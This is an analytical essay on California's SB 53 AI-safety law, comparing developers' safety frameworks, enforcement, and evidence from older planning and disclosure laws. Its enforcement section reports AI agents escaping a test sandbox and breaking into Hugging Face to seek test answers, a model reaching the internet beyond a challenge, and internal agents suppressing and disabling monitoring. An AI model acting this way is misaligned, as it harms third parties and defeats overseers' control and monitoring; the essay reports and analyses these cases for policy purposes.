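Anthropic kept a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
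- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until it matches or exceeds their protection.

A single careless competitor with a comparable model would rule out both situations. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is clear enough. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but the clarification contains no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

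In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. This ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other companies or governments to act. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had added the safeguards despite the same uncertainty.

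Anthropic's argument about safeguards is stronger. The old policy might eventually have required protection against the world's most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers such protection "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national-security agencies. Anthropic could have quietly defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

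The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. That could happen, though the company conceded that it had not happened yet. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

The new policy also added obligations. Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports with an assessment of the overall risk, and must admit when a model poses a serious risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks others already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The policy requires independent experts to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important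 information from the public version. The company said in February that none of its models yet required independent review, although it was running trials.

SB 53 does not seem to have constrained the change. In December, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition intensified. Two months later, it openly gave up an important commitment, partly because of competition. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53's rule about justifying changes would have applied only if the compliance framework contained it too. Anthropic had been publishing and explaining changes to its policy since 2024, before the law existed, so its openness is not good evidence that the law worked.

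Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. In April the company gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in May it changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than the 30 days SB 53 allows for a binding framework.

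### OpenAI's document for two governments

SB 53 affected OpenAI more directly. The company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the new laws. The framework follows SB 53's rules on yearly reviews and on publishing and justifying changes. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the changes, and committees and boards that supervise the company see the important ones.

In some places OpenAI goes no further than SB 53 requires. It says it "may" ask outside experts to help assess a model, which fits the reading that SB 53 lets developers decide whether to use them. It covers internal use of models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. This follows SB 53's wording on internal use but leaves out other dangers, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack.

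OpenAI made one commitment in its SB 53 framework that the law does not require. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The Attorney General could try to enforce this promise because it is in the framework. Proving a violation would be hard, since OpenAI decides what level is acceptable and the framework gives no figure.

Some of the firmest commitments in the document apply only to Europe. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the framework, it promises to draw up a plan to correct this "for the EU Code of Practice". It also promises to update its report on a model if the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, but only for models covered by the EU's AI Act. Californians may still benefit when OpenAI offers the same model in both places, but SB 53 does not guarantee this.

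The division between OpenAI's two documents also leaves a legal uncertainty. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployment. A court might treat that appendix as part of the Frontier Governance Framework, which is binding. If it did not, OpenAI could change the rules in the appendix without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires.

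### xAI removes its numbers

In December 2025, xAI's document, unlike the other companies' documents, set numerical limits on how often a model could misbehave in tests. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company had prepared the questions with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

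These limits were easy to check but not very strict. A model could lie in 49 per cent of the MASK tests and still pass. If a model answered just under 5 per cent of dangerous questions, someone who asked 14 would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts were independent. The answer rate also counts a harmless slip and a usable recipe equally.

Under the December framework, xAI could give normally restricted answers to vetted users, such as safety auditors and large customers under contract, if it believed their purpose was benign. It could also allow answers that anyone could easily find through an internet search.

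xAI replaced this framework on 30 June 2026. The sections on assessing and accepting risk no longer contain either limit, and give no reason for removing them. If the removal was a material change, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days.

The June text is broader in other ways. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and xAI promises to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company also takes cyberattacks more seriously. In December it said its models were less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking, but by June it said frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

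The loss of the numbers probably matters more for enforcement than the broader promise does. The Attorney General could have compared a test result with the earlier figure of 1 in 20. Now the state would have to argue about what xAI meant by "acceptable", and the document leaves that decision to xAI.

Two sentences in xAI's description of how it weighs remaining risk match OpenAI's May framework word for word. They refer to "risk tiers", which OpenAI defines but xAI's risk sections do not. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used the same source. METR (2025) had released a free template for such frameworks, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and warned that the template did not necessarily reflect its view of a good framework. A company can use shared wording and still have sound practices, but readers learn little about xAI from a reference to undefined tiers.

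### How researchers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against criteria in four areas of risk management. For each area, it compared the median company with a "peer ceiling", a combination of the best score that any company achieved on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
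| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who is responsible | 20% | 75% |

Even a framework that combined every company's best practices would have scored only 54 per cent overall. The large gap in governance suggests that many companies could improve quickly by copying arrangements that a competitor already had. Progress in analysing risks may be slower because, the study suggests, some of the methods needed for frontier AI do not yet exist, whereas companies can borrow governance methods from older industries.

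The study also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. It came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so its scores are a baseline and cannot show whether the law has improved the documents. The scores also measure only what companies have written, and a company may do more than it has written down or fail to keep its promises.

Outsiders cannot settle those questions from the published frameworks. OpenAI does not publish its incident response plan or some of its test thresholds, and xAI mentions detailed risk scenarios that its framework does not contain. Cal OES keeps the companies' summaries of internal risks confidential. Readers also cannot tell whether a company's experts disagreed about a release, or how close a model came to a limit, unless the company chooses to publish this. Assessing allegations that particular developers broke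 their frameworks requires evidence of what those developers did, which the frameworks do not contain.

### The value judgements in the frameworks

Companies writing a technical framework also have to decide which harms deserve attention. OpenAI gives more than 50 "fatalities" as an example of severe harm, while SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could still treat that attack as severe harm, since its figure is only an example, but its framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

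The companies also treat nuclear weapons differently from biological ones. OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, partly because a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and material that is very hard to obtain. In December, xAI relied on similar barriers when it concluded that its models posed an "acceptable risk" for nuclear weapons. These priorities are sensible if the barriers hold, but they mean the companies are relying on governments to contain a risk that SB 53 also asks developers to manage.

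How dangerous a model appears also depends on what a company compares it with. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a novice with the tools of 2021 had a one-in-a-million chance of making a deadly pathogen, that existing AI models have raised the chance to ten in a million, and that a new model would raise it to eleven. OpenAI's threshold uses a 2021 baseline, against which the new model would represent an elevenfold increase. Compared with existing models, it would increase the risk by only 10 per cent.

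The comparison with 2021 shows how much danger AI has created, and the comparison with today's models shows how much one more release would add. But if every developer used only the second, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any company judging its own release unacceptable. Anthropic's rule that it must admit when absolute risk is high guards against this to some extent, though the company may still go ahead.

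In the current documents compared in the table, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not define the limit of acceptable risk by a probability or an expected number of deaths. This is partly because nobody can yet estimate such a probability with confidence. But even with a reliable estimate, someone would have to decide how high a chance of disaster was acceptable.

That decision depends on what the public gets in return. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. When it relies on a comparison with rivals, those benefits can include advancing the technology and "considerations related to our mission". Anthropic may be right that a safety-minded company at the frontier makes everyone safer, but it is estimating the value of its own success, and people who never use its models would share the risk.

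OpenAI's rules for accepting risk refer to the probability and scale of harm and the strength of its safeguards, but not to benefits. OpenAI must still give benefits some weight, since it would otherwise have no reason to accept any risk, but it does not explain in the framework how it weighs them.

### The values that guide a model

SB 53 does not require developers to publish the documents that set a model's general values and behaviour. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. In its voluntary policy, the company promises to look for training processes that conflict with the constitution, and its safety goals include systematic measures to make Claude follow it. xAI's frameworks mention instructions to its models, including not to deceive users, but only as part of its safety measures.

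A developer could therefore retrain its model to favour one political party without changing its SB 53 framework, as long as the retraining did not affect catastrophic risk. Even if the retraining required a new transparency report, the developer would not have to disclose the political instructions in it, although they might affect millions of ordinary conversations.

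## How has the law been enforced, and did it reach the incidents of 2026?

In the first ten and a half months of SB 53, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought a case or won a penalty under it. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, but there has been no public result. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, but under two older and more general laws.

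### What the state has published

Cal OES receives reports of critical safety incidents but does not appear to have published how many it has received. Its first annual summary is due in 2027, and CalMatters noted that the summary will not show the public which models pose a threat.

The reports may contain little. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain how it will prevent a repeat. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* called it unclear what consequences would follow after Cal OES received a report.

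Published figures may be lacking because developers have filed no reports or because Cal OES holds some in confidence. The Attorney General's office also declines to confirm or deny investigations, so some could be under way without public notice. The office was still building its expertise when the Legislature passed SB 53. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

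### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI launched as "High" in cybersecurity, a level in its Preparedness Framework for models that could help cause serious cyber harm. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but activated the associated safeguards anyway.

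Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put a protection required by its own framework in place before the release. The framework required special protection against misbehaviour by models with high cyber risk, in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid what they could do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

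OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra protection only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning.

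Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode and a defender of SB 1047 in 2024, did not find the wording ambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

A court would have to choose between the two readings. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach would favour the state here. But a safety framework is not a contract, and a judge might be reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule that could reasonably be read either way. There has been no case under SB 53, so nobody knows which approach a court would take.

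If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would then have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had concluded that it did not, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but does not disprove it, because a model can beat its rivals on a benchmark and still fall short of OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it and ran the tests of whether the model met it.

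The state might also have to prove which document was binding. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until the end of May, so the Midas Project's allegation depends on the Preparedness Framework having been OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. If OpenAI denied this, it would need to identify another published document that met the law's requirements at the time, or it would be admitting that it had violated the law by not publishing a compliant framework.

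OpenAI's good faith might not protect it. SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but not for a developer's failure to follow its framework. If its reading was sincere but mistaken, OpenAI could therefore defeat a claim that it had misled the public and still be liable for not doing what it had promised. A court could consider that sincerity when setting the penalty.

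Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on possible investigations. It does not appear to have announced any outcome since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be particularly embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. That leniency also makes violations harder to prove, because developers choose their own commitments and can keep them vague. The same allegation would be harder to make now, since OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary and promises only "appropriate" safeguards in its binding framework.

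### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as AI agents, programs that let a model use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet.

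The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave that environment or attack another company.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's figures of about 700 agents and an intrusion of roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer data sets, but that its other customer-facing models, data sets and applications were unaffected. There are no reports of deaths or injuries.

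Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but there was no public sign that SB 53's reporting system played a part.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

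The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The attack clearly falls outside the first three and probably outside the fourth.

The **access to model weights** category requires death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Hugging Face hosts many models, but it said the customer material the agents reached was data sets.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The attack resembles a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, except in scale. The definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and, as Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* notes, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But nothing reported about the attack comes close to the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage.

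OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but SB 53's loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a late amendment added this requirement to the categories for model weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, the escape would probably have been reportable. SB 1047's broader definition of an incident would also have given the state a stronger claim to a report.

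The last category, deceiving the developer, is the hardest to rule out because it requires no injury. It does require a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations designed to find out whether a model will deceive its developer. KQED reported that this expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. An earlier test by Anthropic fits the exception better. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, which it did. Mythos then went beyond the challenge and found a way to reach the wider internet, which the exception might not cover.

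OpenAI's stronger argument is that an agent can escape from a sandbox without deceiving anyone. The state would have a better argument if the agents also hid their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, but it would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. That is probably right about reporting, though the law's wording leaves some room for doubt.

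A later discovery at OpenAI fits the fourth category better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents actually did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and a report to Cal OES could have been due within 15 days. Such a report would be confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

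SB 53 might also apply to the July attack because a large frontier developer must follow its framework whether or not an incident is reportable. OpenAI had published its binding framework less than two months before the attack. If it broke a promise in that framework about internal use or security, Bonta could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. He would face the same difficulty as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI wrote the promises in general terms and applies them itself.

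State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked to produce a bill Newsom would sign. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and that Newsom told state agencies in September to recommend ways to widen incident reporting.

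### The state's case against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He then sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI disputes his allegations, and no court has yet tested them.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. He concludes that OpenAI's public assurances about secure sandboxes and constant monitoring were misleading.

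The claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger has some outside support. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED of having worked there on the problem of models getting through a company's infrastructure to reach their goals, and added that it is very difficult to defend against. The state will need to show both that somebody had thought of the danger and that better precautions were available.

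Bonta says the attack was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap is troubling, but it does not show that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rules, which apply only to the four kinds of incident. The severity of the undisclosed incidents also matters, since a brief escape inside a company's network is much less serious than an attack on a hospital.

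Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his claim that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, the state struggled to get a full account of the incidents even by subpoena. SB 53's brief incident reports would not have provided one either.

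OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to understand and address the problem, and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. He told the Associated Press about technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

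OpenAI is right that it was not the only company affected. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the July attack, as Constantin reported. But other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's precautions adequate, and improvements made after July are little evidence of whether it was careful enough before.

### Why the older laws were more useful

The complaint's title page cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision in the Civil Code, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because courts can treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, the state could still use SB 53 to support its case. It can also argue, without relying on SB 53, that OpenAI's practices were unfair or that the company's statements were likely to deceive the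 public.

A public nuisance is a harmful interference with a community's shared rights. Businesses have traditionally faced such claims over harms such as pollution. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

For this case, the older laws have several advantages over SB 53:

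| | SB 53 | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A breach of the framework or of one of the law's other duties | A prohibited business practice, or unreasonable interference with public rights |
| Who sets the standard for testing | Mostly the developer, in its framework | The court |
| Which models count | Those above the compute threshold | Any model |
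| Harm | No injury needed for a framework violation, but most reportable incidents require harm | No deaths or catastrophic damage needed |
| Main remedy | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Court orders to change the practices, along with penalties and repayment |

The state probably cares most about the court orders, because it wants OpenAI to test its models differently. Xinhua reports that Bonta is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more, but the state would have to connect those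 profits to the tests or the statements, and the most capable model in the July test had not yet gone on sale.

Bonta may have another source of leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says the company signed a binding agreement with him when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. It gave the state a say in how OpenAI oversees its models, which SB 53 does not do for any developer.

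Under the older laws, a judge would have to decide how securely a developer must contain a dangerous model, which brings back the uncertainty that critics had seen in SB 1047. At least someone other than OpenAI would decide. But the ruling would come after the attack, and until the court ruled, other developers would have to guess what it would require.

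## Does making firms publish and follow their own plans change what they do?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether it has made any developer more careful. Governments have used its two main tools, mandatory safety plans and mandatory disclosure, for much longer. American food processors and chemical plants have had to write safety plans since the 1990s, and water suppliers, restaurants and large retailers have had to publish information about themselves. Researchers have measured how some of them responded.

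### When to make firms write a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways to regulate a risk. A government can prescribe equipment or procedures, which works best when firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can require firms to achieve a result, if that result is cheap to measure. If neither condition holds, it can make firms plan for the risk themselves, since they know their own operations best.

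The case for having firms write their own plans fits frontier AI fairly well. Nobody can measure how much a model adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic, and the technology changes too fast for a fixed list of safeguards. But Coglianese and Lazer were also writing about rules that cover many sites, such as a federal chemical-safety rule for more than 25,000 facilities. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could study every plan closely.

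Whether a duty to plan changes anything depends on what the firm stands to gain. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the firm first compares the cost of planning, C, with E(M), the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan. Once it has planned, it learns the actual payoff, M, and decides whether to go ahead. The government can penalise a failure to plan, a failure to carry out the plan, or both:

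| Is planning expected to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(M) is more than C | Yes, M is positive | Nothing |
| No, E(M) is less than C | Yes, M is positive | Planning |
| Yes, E(M) is more than C | No, M is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| No, E(M) is less than C | No, M is negative | Both |

A duty to carry out plans can also discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and the law will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected gain falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan.

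An AI developer whose tests might delay a valuable release probably belongs in the last row of the table, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case. SB 53 imposes both duties. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the regulator cannot evaluate the planning, firms will probably adopt the plans that cost them least. In California, such a plan could be the single afternoon of testing in the earlier example.

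### Food, chemicals and pollution

In the 1990s, federal agencies began requiring meat, poultry and fish processors to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit at each point, and monitor it. According to figures that Coglianese and Lazer collected, Salmonella in meat and poultry then fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Illness from seven food-borne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. In the chemical industry, where federal rules also required safety plans, damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997.

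These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. The chemical figure is especially weak, because the first of the federal rules dates from 1992, halfway through the period. The Department of Agriculture introduced limits on Salmonella alongside the planning rule, so the improvement in the meat and poultry figures cannot be attributed to the plans alone.

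Three years after the rule for fish processors took effect, most of their plans still violated it. Inspectors visited about once a year to look at a single product line, and in about half of the visits that line was not running. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. A plant could therefore have followed its plan and still missed a hazard.

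Better evidence comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen states adopted planning requirements in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used this difference between states to study the effect of planning, following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

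The comparison matters because pollution was falling anyway. Massachusetts said its planning law was at least partly responsible for an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but many nearby states without such a law also did better than the national average. Bennear's comparison removes declines that all plants shared, but it cannot fully rule out that the states that passed these laws were also pressing polluters in other ways.

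The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can make reported pollution rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A related working paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, estimated that pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent, and that fees and penalties worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

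The Massachusetts law differs from SB 53 in ways that make it hard to predict the same success for California. Massachusetts does not make firms follow their plans and keeps the plans secret, yet about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using less of an expensive chemical often saves money, and many firms only had to be prompted to look for those savings. Weeks of testing for biological risks seldom saves a developer money. Massachusetts also requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan, while SB 53 lets a developer publish its framework without outside approval.

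### Reports on drinking water

The clearest evidence for disclosure comes from tap water. In 1996, Congress required local water suppliers to produce annual reports on their water quality, including any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it locally, and smaller ones had to provide it only on request.

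In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that larger suppliers that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the same study found a 40 to 57 per cent cut in severe health violations. But the study covered only one state, which had too few suppliers to separate the effect of mailing reports from the effect of publishing them.

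In a later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) collected records on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one small enough to be exempt, then compared how violations changed after 1998, the first year the reports covered. Suppliers that had to publish had about 0.04 fewer health violations a year than they would otherwise have had, a fall of roughly 33 per cent from an average of 0.12. The improvement lasted until the study ended. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the law had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, which suggests that violations in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

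The result has weak points. When Baker and colleagues dropped suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controlled more flexibly for size, they could no longer identify an effect. The duty to mail reports, which accounted for the Massachusetts result, made no significant difference in their main national comparison, although it did in a second model. States correctly reported only about three-quarters of health violations to the federal database. Suppliers may also have sampled their water strategically to avoid recording violations, as earlier research had found, and this could not be detected in the national data.

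It is unclear why the reports worked. Customers could not switch suppliers, and the effect did not consistently depend on local income, race, education or politics, as it might have if angry residents had forced the change. Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely learned from preparing the reports and improved their methods, though the researchers had no data on those methods. If they are right, SB 53 could help even if hardly anyone reads the frameworks, because writing one makes managers examine their own tests. The benefit would probably be greatest for a company new to frontier AI, because the established developers had already been writing frameworks for years.

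Unlike water suppliers, whose reports disclosed violations of limits set by the federal government, an AI developer can avoid a violation under SB 53 by choosing a looser limit.

### Restaurant grades and forced labour

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows were for years the best-known success story for disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Restaurants' hygiene scores also rose.

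*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that better data and methods did not support the earlier finding that hygiene grades reduced illness. A large Salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen without them as the outbreak ended. The method behind the earlier finding also showed an apparent benefit in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the fall in illness is no longer good evidence that grades protect health. This should worry supporters of SB 53, because the restaurants had official inspectors and a common scale, which AI developers do not have.

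The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is closer to SB 53 in design. It requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose their efforts against forced labour in five areas, such as auditing suppliers, but a company can comply by stating that it makes no effort. In *Mandated Social Disclosure* (2018), Birkey, Guidry, Islam and Patten found that most of the retailers they studied had published a statement, but that the statements were more symbolic than substantive. A study of published statements also cannot show whether fewer people worked in forced labour, because a company could publish a thorough statement and keep buying from the same suppliers.

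SB 53 improves on that law by requiring developers to follow what they publish and by allowing civil penalties. But it too lets the company decide most of the content.

### The conditions for success

Four features help to explain the differences between these laws:

| | Comparable measure | Someone able to act on it | Outside check | Frequent, observable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water reports | Violations of federal limits | Mainly the suppliers' own managers | State and federal regulators | Violations recorded every year |
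| Toxic-chemical plans | Pounds released | Plant managers looking for savings | A certified planner, in Massachusetts | Releases reported every year |
| Restaurant grades | A common hygiene score | Customers | County inspectors | Regular inspections, though illness is hard to trace |
| Supply-chain statements | None | Shoppers and investors, in theory | None required | Few, because forced labour is hidden |
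| SB 53 | None | Legislators, journalists, employees and the Attorney General | None before release | Very few |

Four older laws are too few to prove that each condition is necessary. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) discusses research suggesting that mandatory planning rules have stronger effects than voluntary ones, but it also emphasizes how little evidence there is. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* also says that claims for one type of regulation over another are too often anecdotal. Still, the conditions help show where SB 53 is weakest.

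Under SB 53, developers choose their own tests, so readers cannot easily rank the developers. A common score would help, but it could also lead companies to work on whatever is easiest to improve. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of sites that had to disclose their toxic emissions. Large firms reduced their total emissions but, relative to smaller firms, did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. AI developers could similarly train a model to refuse the exact questions in a public test while leaving more dangerous abilities untouched.

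Disclosure depends on an audience that can act on it. A business customer could choose a more careful developer, but it may care more about price and performance, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The Attorney General can do little about a weak framework unless the Legislature changes the law.

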